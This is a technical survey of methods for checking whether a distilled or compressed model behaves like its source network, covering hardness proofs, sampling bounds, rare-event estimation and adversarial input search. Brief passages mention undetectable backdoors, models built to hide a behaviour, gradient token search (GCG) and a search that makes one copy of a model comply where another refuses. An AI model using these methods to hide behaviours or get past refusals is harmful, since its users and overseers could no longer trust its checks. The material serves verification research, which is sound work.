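Suppose a network recommends doses between 0 and 10 milligrams, and we compare it with a model that always outputs 0, using a tolerance of 8 milligrams. The two are ε-equivalent exactly when the network never recommends 8 milligrams or more. Checking ε-equivalence therefore includes checking whether an output can reach a given range, which Sälzer and Lange proved is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The shortcut for exact equality doesn't help because it only detects that two networks differ somewhere, not by how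 much.

Exact equality is easy to check for networks with one hidden layer, but a distilled model rarely matches its source exactly. Approximate equality might hold, but it is computationally hard to check. Relaxing the claim further, to agreement on the top answer, doesn't make checking easy, because Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding a violation of top-1 equivalence is also NP-complete.

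### Trees and sequence models

Two decision trees are easy to compare. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so a checker can pair every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other and look for pairs whose boxes overlap but whose answers differ. For two trees with 1,000 leaves each, that means checking a million pairs. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) credits an efficient method for this comparison to earlier work by Cockett.

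The difficulty returns when one of the models is an ensemble, in which many trees vote. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) proves that checking whether a single tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard. The proof again starts from SAT. Each clause of a formula gets a small tree that votes "yes" when the clause holds, and additional trees, one fewer than there are clauses, always vote "no". The "yes" votes win only if every clause holds, so the ensemble matches a tree that always answers "no" exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Trying all combinations soon becomes infeasible. For example, 20 features with ten thresholds each divide the input space into 11²⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

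Checking finite automata is much like checking single trees. A checker can run two deterministic automata side by side and visit every pair of states they can reach together. Any pair in which one automaton accepts and the other rejects gives a counterexample, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two automata's state counts. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder, if the automata are nondeterministic, meaning that one symbol may lead to several next states.

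A recurrent network that stores its hidden state with limited precision is also a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) puts the number of states at 2^(kD) for D hidden numbers of k bits each. Ten 16-bit numbers give 2¹⁶⁰ states, so a complete check that runs the two machines side by side is possible in principle but impractical unless the network uses very few of its states.

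For networks with unlimited precision, equivalence checking is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved this for a ReLU recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton. Such a network can store a stack of symbols in the digits of one hidden number, and with two stacks it can simulate any computer program. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses the same fact to prove that the equivalence of two recurrent language models is undecidable. One model can be built to match the other for as long as a simulated program keeps running, so deciding whether the two are equivalent would mean deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

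Undecidability does not strictly apply to deployed networks, because real hardware has limited precision. Declaring a finite domain also avoids undecidability in practice, but Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that exact comparison on a finite set of strings is still EXP-hard. No polynomial-time method can therefore exist, and this conclusion does not depend on any unproven assumption.

They also found a more favourable case, in which both models assign probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings. An algorithm can then approximate the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any single string. It works through the strings until the rest have too little total probability to matter. This guarantee is weak for long texts because each one has a tiny probability under either model, so the models could rank long texts in completely different orders and still differ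 very little by this measure.

Bergsträßer and colleagues studied idealised transformers in which each attention head picks out exactly one position. They proved that deciding whether two of these accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method can do it. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits when N is 10. The shortest input that reveals a difference may therefore be far too long to write down. Limiting input length removes such extremes, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

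### A network that almost always outputs 0

Even someone with complete access to a network faces these limits. As a puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street published a hand-built network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network has about 2,500 linear layers, takes a short text as input, and outputs 0 on almost everything, including the sample input "vegetable dog". The simplest distilled model, which always outputs 0, would pass nearly any test without being equivalent to the network.

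The last two layers show that "always 0" is probably wrong. They compare sixteen bytes from the earlier layers with sixteen fixed values. As in the partition example above, they apply the weights 1, −2 and 1 to three shifted copies of each byte, which gives 1 if the byte matches and 0 if it doesn't. A final constant of −15 makes the output 1 only if all sixteen match. The remaining task was to find an input that produces those bytes.

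A university student named Alex turned the network into an integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables recorded whether each ReLU was active. The solver did not finish. Alex then merged units that only copied a value and removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative input. This cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

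Next, Alex worked out the range of values that each unit could take. Many ranges were as narrow as 0 to 1, so Alex could rewrite the problem for a SAT solver, with one true-or-false variable for each possible value of each unit. That version had 200,000 variables. After a day, the solver had reduced them to 20,000, but it made no further progress.

Alex reasoned that the puzzle's designer had presumably chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles a message into a short fixed-length code. Alex ran several common hash functions on the same inputs, and the sixteen bytes matched MD5. This gave a much better distilled model, which outputs 1 if the input's MD5 hash equals the sixteen fixed bytes and 0 otherwise.

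That model isn't exact either, because the bytes inside the network no longer match MD5 on inputs longer than 32 characters. The network records the input's length in bits using four bytes, each of which should hold a number from 0 to 255. For 48 characters, or 384 bits, the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. When Alex reported this, Jane Street replied that the bug was unintentional.

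The bug is easy to see in the sixteen hash bytes but almost impossible to detect from the final output. On a typical long input, the network and the MD5 program both output 0 because neither hash matches the target. Yet they must disagree on an enormous number of inputs. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁷ strings of 55 lowercase letters and only about 3 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, so some 2 × 10³⁹ of those strings should have the target as their true MD5 hash. The program outputs 1 on each of them, and the network almost certainly outputs 0. Nobody has a practical way to find one of these strings, since that would require inverting MD5. Anyone who compared only outputs would therefore conclude that the program matched the network perfectly.

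Alex eventually solved the puzzle by guessing. Jane Street had hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, and a long enough word list contained both. The hint made the domain small enough for a computer to search completely. Analyzing the network's layers had not narrowed it enough for that.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of models differ on inputs that no efficient search through their outputs can find.

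### Pairs that escape the worst case

A hardness proof shows that no method is fast on every pair of models, but not how hard any particular pair is. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and Jane Street's network contains a function that cryptographers designed to resist inversion. Ordinary training might never produce networks like these, but a developer could build one to hide a behaviour.

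Experience with other NP-hard problems is encouraging. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that integer-programming solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms as well as better hardware. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree that exactly reproduces a given ensemble is hard, but they still found it for many datasets of practical interest. How well solvers handle pairs of neural networks has to be measured.

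Some networks also avoid the worst case because of their structure. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a polynomial-time test of exact equality for bottleneck networks, a class of networks with two hidden layers. The test requires generic weights, meaning weights free of coincidences such as exact cancellations, and almost all weight settings are generic. But it decides only exact equality, and only between networks of the same shape, whereas a distilled model usually has a different form from its source.

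A checker can also be sound without being complete. A checker that can return "unknown" can quickly certify the easy regions of the domain and list the regions it could not decide. The coverage claim then excludes those regions.

Developers who design the distilled model themselves can make it easy to analyse. They can keep an automaton to a few hundred states, use one tree instead of an ensemble, or replace attention heads with short programs and declare a domain small enough for a solver to finish. None of this simplifies the original network, so comparing the two can still be hard.

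## Differential testing on sampled inputs

Differential testing means running two models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. It works on any two models that a tester can run, whatever their size or form, so it avoids the obstacles to complete checking. But it supports only a statistical conclusion about the distribution the inputs were sampled from.

### From a count of disagreements to a bound

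A tester first chooses an input distribution, for example the prescriptions a hospital sends to a dosing network, and a relation the two models' outputs should satisfy, such as having the same top answer. The tester then draws n inputs independently from that distribution, runs both models on each one and counts the disagreements.

Suppose there are none. The true disagreement rate p, meaning the probability that a random input from the distribution is a disagreement, may still be above zero. Each input has a probability of 1 − p of showing agreement, so all n inputs show agreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence:

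p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a disagreement. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

A million inputs with no disagreements still allow a true disagreement rate of up to 3 in a million. If the deployed network answers a billion queries a day, that could mean 3,000 disagreements a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take about 3 billion test inputs.

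When a test finds disagreements, the tester can still compute a bound, but the 3 in 3/n rises to about 4.7 for one disagreement, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten. Each disagreement also disproves any claim that the models agree on every input.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If some inputs become 100 times more common after deployment, the disagreement rate can rise up to 100-fold, from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. An attacker who knows one counterexample can raise the rate to 100% by sending it repeatedly.

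Random sampling also gives much weaker bounds for rare groups of inputs than for all inputs together. In the earlier dosing example, one prescription in 100,000 contained a dangerous combination of medicines, so a million random prescriptions would include about ten of these. If the models agree on all ten, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that they disagree on at most 26% of such prescriptions. A tester concerned about this combination should sample it separately, because 300 such prescriptions without a disagreement would lower the bound to 1%.

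The test inputs must also play no part in building the distilled model. A program that stored the source network's answers to the million test inputs would pass the test but might be wrong on every other input. The same problem is less obvious when developers fix the disagreements a test finds and then repeat the test on the same inputs. They need a fresh sample for each new bound.

The source network can give different outputs for the same input, as the earlier experiments with number formats and hardware showed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can shrink before its decisions change, measures this variation, or noise floor. It follows earlier work that ran the same model with different software, after restarts and in different batch sizes, and reported only the changes beyond those that these conditions caused.

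### Changed answers behind equal accuracy

Developers often compare two models by their accuracy on a benchmark instead of by their individual answers. This can miss many disagreements, because two models with equal accuracy may make their mistakes on different inputs. If both models are 50% accurate, they could disagree on every input.

The best measurements come from quantised models, which are copies of a network with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a quantised language model and its original, each on one benchmark task. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Across all 145, the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 7.2%.

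In the most extreme case, a quantised model from 2023 changed from right to wrong on 17.17% of 198 questions and from wrong to right on another 17.17%, so its score stayed the same although about a third of its results changed. These figures can understate the differences because they don't count a wrong answer that changes to another wrong answer.

Newer quantisation methods change fewer answers. The median share of answers that switched was 13.7% for community-made quantised versions of 2023-era models and 4.8% for one vendor's more recent quantised versions of Llama 3.1. In both groups, however, this share was about five times the median change in accuracy. Neither group is a random sample of quantised models, so the ratio may not hold beyond these published results.

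Singh also calculates how many questions an evaluation needs to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin m. If a share d of the questions switch and the true accuracies are equal, the number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

If the two models differ on 12% of the questions, the median across all the comparisons, and the margin is 2 percentage points, the test needs 1,855 questions to have an 80% chance of success with a 5% limit on false certification. Passing shows only that the models' accuracies are similar. They could still differ on 12% of the questions, so a developer who needs the same individual answers has to bound the disagreement rate itself.

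Readers usually can't calculate that rate from published reports. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or individual results for the tasks it was based on. The claims may well be true, but readers can't check them from the evidence provided.

Quantised models keep the original's architecture and approximate its weights, so a distilled model with a different form will probably disagree with its source more often than a quantised one. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) measured disagreement for small GPT-style models that predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. A model trained without a teacher disagreed with the teacher on 25.2% of predictions, and the best distilled model disagreed on 21.4%. In these experiments, distillation increased agreement on wrong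 predictions much more than on right ones.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), even students with the same architecture as their teacher never reached full agreement with it on the top answer. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how well distilled language models performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers. A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a student closely matches its teacher.

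Sometimes a report gives a divergence between two models but not their answers. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined which divergence best indicates how many answers have changed. The study used 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models, and gave each copy the same preceding text as its original. The best guide was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

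TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. For 95% of the copies, the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore corresponds to about 4% of top tokens changing.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. For small perturbations, the share of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the average KL divergence, but the multiplier depends on the model and the text. By Almeida Felicio's figures, an average of 0.01 could correspond to changes in about 1% to 6% of top tokens. In comparisons of two compressed models across different originals and texts, the model with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

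These ratios come mainly from small changes to a network's weights. A decision tree or program can make very different kinds of errors, so its tester should count disagreements directly.

### Average and worst cases in three circuits

An average divergence can hide failures, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for them in three circuits that other researchers published.

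The first circuit performs indirect object identification, the earlier task with Anna and Tom, in GPT-2 small. The second, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third is from a four-layer network and predicts the next parameter name in a Python docstring, the text that documents a function.

For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs that fit the same template with different details. They ran the full network on each ordinary input, then ran the circuit on the same input with every connection outside the circuit set to the value it would have had on a corrupted input. They paired every ordinary input with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs per task, and calculated the KL divergence from the network's output to the circuit's for each pair.

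This test was harsher than the one the circuits' discoverers had used. They had compared matched pairs in which, for example, the names changed but the place and the object stayed the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the harsher test is fair because the proposed mechanism for naming the recipient doesn't depend on the place or the object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a test with a million matched pairs per task.

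| KL divergence | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any pair: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Any pair: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched pairs: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairs: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

With matched pairs, the average for indirect object identification falls from 5.15 to 0.59, but the maximum is still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

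The failures occurred on ordinary sentences. In the worst case for indirect object identification, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives away a basketball. GPT-2 small predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and a breakdown of all the pairs confirmed that the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. Some components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts, but that wouldn't explain the other four of the ten worst pairs, which involved a basketball. The test also used only eight objects, so it could have missed failures caused by others.

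For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the ordinary input. This means information from the corrupted input was reaching the output through connections that the circuit's description treats as unimportant.

The circuit for years did much better. Its worst pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted input ending in 01, which allows almost any answer. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit and the network had the same top answer. With matched pairs, the divergence was never above 0.60, but the top answers sometimes differed. For a start year of 1520, for instance, the network's top answer was 1530 and the circuit's was 1521. Both are valid, so this is a failure only if the circuit is supposed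 to match the network.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers found these cases by random sampling, not by deliberate search. The maximum in the table is only the largest divergence in the sample, and the true maximum may be higher. Because of this, they also derived a way to bound a percentile of the divergence. The tester chooses a percentile p and a safety margin h, both as fractions, then sorts n independent results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k = ⌈(p + h)n⌉, rounding up. The probability that this result is at least as large as the true percentile is

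P(B ≤ k − 1)

where B is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. A "success" here is a result below the true percentile. Two of their examples are:

| Percentile | Safety margin | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 percentage points | 95% | 59 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 percentage points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

With 59 samples, the formula selects the largest result. The probability that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The zero-failure bound follows from the same calculation. If 59 inputs produce no disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 5%.

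The formula requires independent samples, and the million pairs in the main test are not independent because each ordinary input appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which is cautious. Zero disagreements would then have given a bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the disagreement rate, rather than 3 in a million. They drew the matched pairs independently, so all million of those count as independent samples.

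These were early circuits in small models, and newer circuits may be more accurate. But later research has found further problems with average scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can match the full model on one input but compute a very different function on others. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), researchers edited known circuits to make variants of equal size, then compared each variant's faithfulness score with how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out inputs. A clearly worse circuit sometimes scored higher than a better one, whether the researchers replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with zeros, averages or values from other inputs.

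*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures agreement separately on prompts that the model answers correctly and prompts that it gets wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, a circuit that always gives the right answer will agree with it on 95% of all prompts but on none of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The second score is the relevant one for predicting when the model will fail.

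### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Sampling n inputs alone can't measure the probability of events much rarer than 1 in n. For example, 65,536 random inputs have less than a 0.01% chance of including a one-in-a-billion event. Researchers have developed several methods for estimating such small probabilities, so far mostly for the outputs of a single model.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens followed by a colon, and sampled each token independently. The rare event was that a particular target token received the highest logit. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities and selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then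 estimated these probabilities with a budget of roughly 65,536 model runs.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) is its new one, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose only one input triggers the event, and its original probability is one in a million. If the tester raises its probability to one in 100, it should appear about 100 times in 10,000 draws. Each appearance counts as 0.0001, so the total is about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct answer of about one in a million.

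A good new distribution is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's methods draws a batch of 256 inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's logit. It samples the tokens with higher estimates more often in the next batch, repeats this for 256 batches and averages the corrected results. Another method takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

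In principle, importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average, but if no sampled input triggers the event, the estimate is zero. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that a poorly chosen distribution can perform worse than ordinary sampling, because a few unlikely inputs may carry very large weights.

Activation extrapolation estimates an event's probability without needing to find an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton's main version runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the activations just before the final layer. It identifies a direction in which activations need to move to produce the target token, then splits each recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder creates about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the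 target token.

The method assumes that the two parts are independent. If large values of one part usually occur with large values of the other, the artificial activations will contain the wrong combinations and the estimate will be biased. Wu and Hilton found that using many more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that this assumption limits the method's accuracy.

Estimating an output's probability without searching for inputs has a clear advantage when search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives its probability immediately. For Jane Street's puzzle network, this reasoning implies that a random short text has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of producing a nonzero output. The rate is vastly higher over pairs of English words, because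 the puzzle's answer was one such pair. The accuracy of such estimates therefore depends on what they assume about the inputs.

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to image classifiers. It needs a score that is negative when the event doesn't happen and reaches zero when it does, such as the target's logit minus the highest other logit. One version works like this:

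1. Draw a set of random inputs and find the score that the top 40% reach.
2. Discard the inputs below that level and copy the others until the set is back to its original size.
3. Make small random changes to the copies, rejecting any that would take the score below the level. An acceptance rule keeps the inputs in proportion to their original probabilities.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that passed each level.

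If 40% of samples pass each level, 23 levels are enough to reach a probability of about one in a billion, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Small random changes are easy to make to an image but not to text, where replacing one token can change the output abruptly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu therefore applied splitting to the activations just before the final layer. They fitted a probability distribution to 65,536 recorded activations, then moved 2,000 activations through successive levels. They compared this method with importance sampling and activation extrapolation, using the same models, input distributions and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton.

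Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Their standard deviation ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as activation extrapolation.

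Wu and Hilton ranked importance sampling above activation extrapolation, while Parulekar and Liu found the reverse. A major reason is that they handled estimates of zero differently. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, and they also fixed a bug in the activation extrapolation code. Their comparison is closer to real use, because a tester who needs an estimate doesn't know the true probabilities.

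The choice between activation extrapolation and splitting depends on whether underestimates matter more than overestimates. Splitting generally did better when the two counted equally, although its advantage became less consistent after Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable true probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by almost half. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more. For checking equivalence, an underestimate is usually the more dangerous error because it makes a distilled model look safer than it is. An importance-sampling estimate of zero is especially easy to misread as proof that no disagreements exist.

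Splitting in activation space can produce severe underestimates too. Parulekar and Liu tested it on 12 target tokens using random hexadecimal text, the hardest distribution. When they fitted a normal distribution to the activations, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for their usual choice, a distribution that gives extreme values more probability. A tester may not know which distribution is right for a new model. The method may also reach some activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

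### Using disagreement as the rare event

A tester could adapt these methods to equivalence checking by making "the two models disagree" the rare event. No published study appears to have tried this. The main requirement is a score that indicates how close an input comes to causing a disagreement. If a is the source network's top answer on input x, and gᵢ(x) is the distilled model's score for answer i, one option is

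s(x) = max over i ≠ a of gᵢ(x) − gₐ(x)

Ignoring ties, the score s is above zero exactly when the distilled model prefers a different answer from the original network. For ε-equivalence, the score would be ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ − ε, where f(x) and g(x) are the two models' outputs. Splitting could move inputs through rising levels of s, and importance sampling could draw inputs with high s more often.

A decision tree may give only an answer, without scores. The tester could then steer towards inputs where the source network's top two logits are close, because disagreements should occur there if the tree has a threshold slightly in the wrong place. This would not help find a missing rule, such as one for an unusual drug combination where the network confidently recommends a referral and the tree recommends a dose.

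Activation extrapolation would need more changes because it estimates the probability of one target answer at a time. With a ten-class classifier, the tester could concatenate the two models' final activations, estimate the probability of each of the 90 pairs of different answers, and add the results. But a good distilled model responds to the same input features as its source, so the two sets of activations would depend strongly on each other. Treating parts of them as independent might produce many disagreements that no real input could cause.

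The binary adder from the first section would be a good test case for these methods, because its domain is small enough to compute the exact disagreement rate. Researchers could compare that rate with each method's estimate from only a few thousand runs before relying on the method for models too large to check completely.

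## Searching for inputs on which the models disagree

Adversarial search uses the result of each run to choose the next input, instead of drawing every input at random. It can find a disagreement that random testing would almost never reach, but it can't estimate how often two models disagree, because it steers towards unusual inputs.

The search looks for the input x in the declared domain that maximizes a disagreement score s(x), which rises as x comes closer to making the two models disagree. The score suggested earlier for multilevel splitting, which is above zero when the distilled model's top answer differs from the source model's, also works here.

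### Following the gradient

If both models are differentiable, the tester can compute the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. Gradient ascent repeats the step

x ← x + η · ∇s(x)

where ∇s(x) is the gradient and η sets the step size.

For example, the one-input network from the first section has the logit f(x) = ReLU(x − 3) − 2 and answers "yes" above 5. Suppose its distilled model is linear, with the logit g(x) = 0.5x − 2.75, and answers "yes" above 5.5. To find an input where only the source answers "yes", we can use

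s(x) = min(f(x), −g(x))

At x = 4, the score is −1 and its slope is 1. With η = 0.4, the search moves to 4.4, 4.8 and 5.2, where f is 0.2 and g is −0.15, so the models disagree. From x = 2, the same search never moves, because the ReLU outputs zero there and the slope is zero. A tester should therefore start from many points.

The score has to involve both models. An ordinary adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make one model give a wrong answer, and a close copy of that model will often give the same wrong answer. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated 10,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits with two standard attacks. On average, only 18.6 of them made a compressed model disagree with its original.

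A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundary, so gradients can't guide the search. Many compressed networks don't provide gradients either, because integer weights have no defined gradient and the software that runs these networks usually returns only the final output. In these cases the search has to try changes to the input and keep the ones that raise the score.

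### Mutating and generating images

Tian and colleagues built a search of this kind, called DFLARE, for image classifiers. It starts from an ordinary image on which the two models agree and repeats four steps:

1. Change the best image so far by altering random pixels, adding noise or blurring it.
2. Run both models on the result, and stop if their top answers differ.
3. Otherwise, calculate the new image's fitness. Keep the image if its fitness is at least as high as that of the best image so far, and discard it if not.
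4. Return to the first step, or give up after 180 seconds.

The fitness of an image x is

H(x) = D(x)/0.001 + O(x)

Here D(x) is the difference between the probabilities that the two models give their shared top answer. O(x) is 1 if the models' outputs are unlike any pair of outputs seen so far in the search, and 0 otherwise. If the source gives "4" a probability of 0.93 and the compressed model gives it 0.90, the first term is 30. An image that lowers the second probability to 0.88 raises the term to 50. O(x) only matters when two images have almost the same D. The search can then choose an image that produces new outputs even if its D is slightly smaller, which helps the search leave dead ends.

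Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of models, each an original and its pruned, quantised or distilled version. It found a disagreement from every one of the 500 starting images per pair, after an average of 25 runs of both models. DiffChaser, an earlier genetic search, needed about 3,600 runs and succeeded from only 12 to 21% of the starting images on ImageNet, the hardest dataset. Without the novelty term, DFLARE's average success rate fell to 83%, and it needed about 55 times as many runs.

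One of the quantised digit classifiers disagreed with its original on only 5 of 10,000 test images, yet DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, after 117 runs on average. A distilled version of VGG-16, a larger image classifier, was slightly more accurate than its original (87.6% against 87.5%), and DFLARE took about six runs to find a disagreement.

DFLARE keeps pixel values within the legal range, so every result is a valid image file. However, a heavily blurred or noisy image may be nothing like what a camera would produce, and so may fall outside the declared domain. Tian and colleagues also used the counterexamples to train a small network to correct the compressed model's answers, but it fixed at most 48% of the disagreements held out from its training.

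To get more realistic images, *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches through the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. DiffGAN searches over latent vectors of 100 numbers, so every image it tries comes from the generator.

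DiffGAN starts with 100 random vectors and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which combines pairs of vectors, makes small random changes and keeps the results that score best on two objectives, divergence and diversity. Divergence is the distance between the two models' probability vectors, plus 1 if their top answers differ. Diversity is the distance between the generated image and the most similar group of disagreements found so far. At the end, it removes images that the discriminator rejects or that have too little structural similarity to any real image.

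Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DiffGAN on eight pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy. The models in each pair differed in architecture, training data, training method or settings, and neither was a copy of the other. In equal time, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, a tool that mutates existing images. People who inspected samples of the images on which DiffGAN found disagreements judged 80 to 91% of the handwritten digits and 71 to 78% of the small colour photographs valid.

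For one pair of photograph classifiers, DiffGAN found 109,146 disagreements when it searched with divergence as its only objective, 14,538 with diversity alone, and 80,700 with both. The largest set was also by far the most repetitive. The number of disagreements therefore doesn't show how many separate faults a search has found, or how often users would encounter them. DiffGAN also can't find a disagreement on an image that its generator never produces.

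### Searching over text

DFLARE and DiffGAN come from earlier work on images. The search is harder for language models because text is discrete, so a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace just one token in a 20-token text.

The usual method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to narrow the choice of token replacements. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's index in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the network processes. Because this multiplication is differentiable, one backward pass estimates the effect of every possible replacement at every position in the input. GCG samples some of the most promising replacements,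 runs the model on each and keeps the best.

As *ADAPT* (2026) points out, ranking token swaps by gradient assumes that the gradient predicts the effect of a complete swap. This assumption can fail badly. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e, and the search minimises the loss (e − 1)². The current token has e = 0, so the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The gradient predicts a change of −1.8 for a token at 0.9 and −10 for a token at 5. The second looks much better, but its actual loss is 16, compared with 0.01 for the first. GCG therefore runs the candidates through the model to compute their actual losses instead of relying on the estimates.

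One experiment in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) measured the effect of restricting a search to real tokens. The search looked for 20 tokens that would make a small language model answer in German. When it could use any embeddings, including ones that match no token, it succeeded on 97% of prompts for one model and 93% for another, better than the search over real tokens. But embeddings that match no token can't come from text, so a disagreement they cause isn't a counterexample for a system that accepts only text.

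The closest equivalent of DFLARE for language models is PrecisionDiff, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*. It treats one model in two number formats as two models, and looks for text to append to a prompt so that one version declines the request and the other complies. Its score has two parts:

loss = L₁ + L₂

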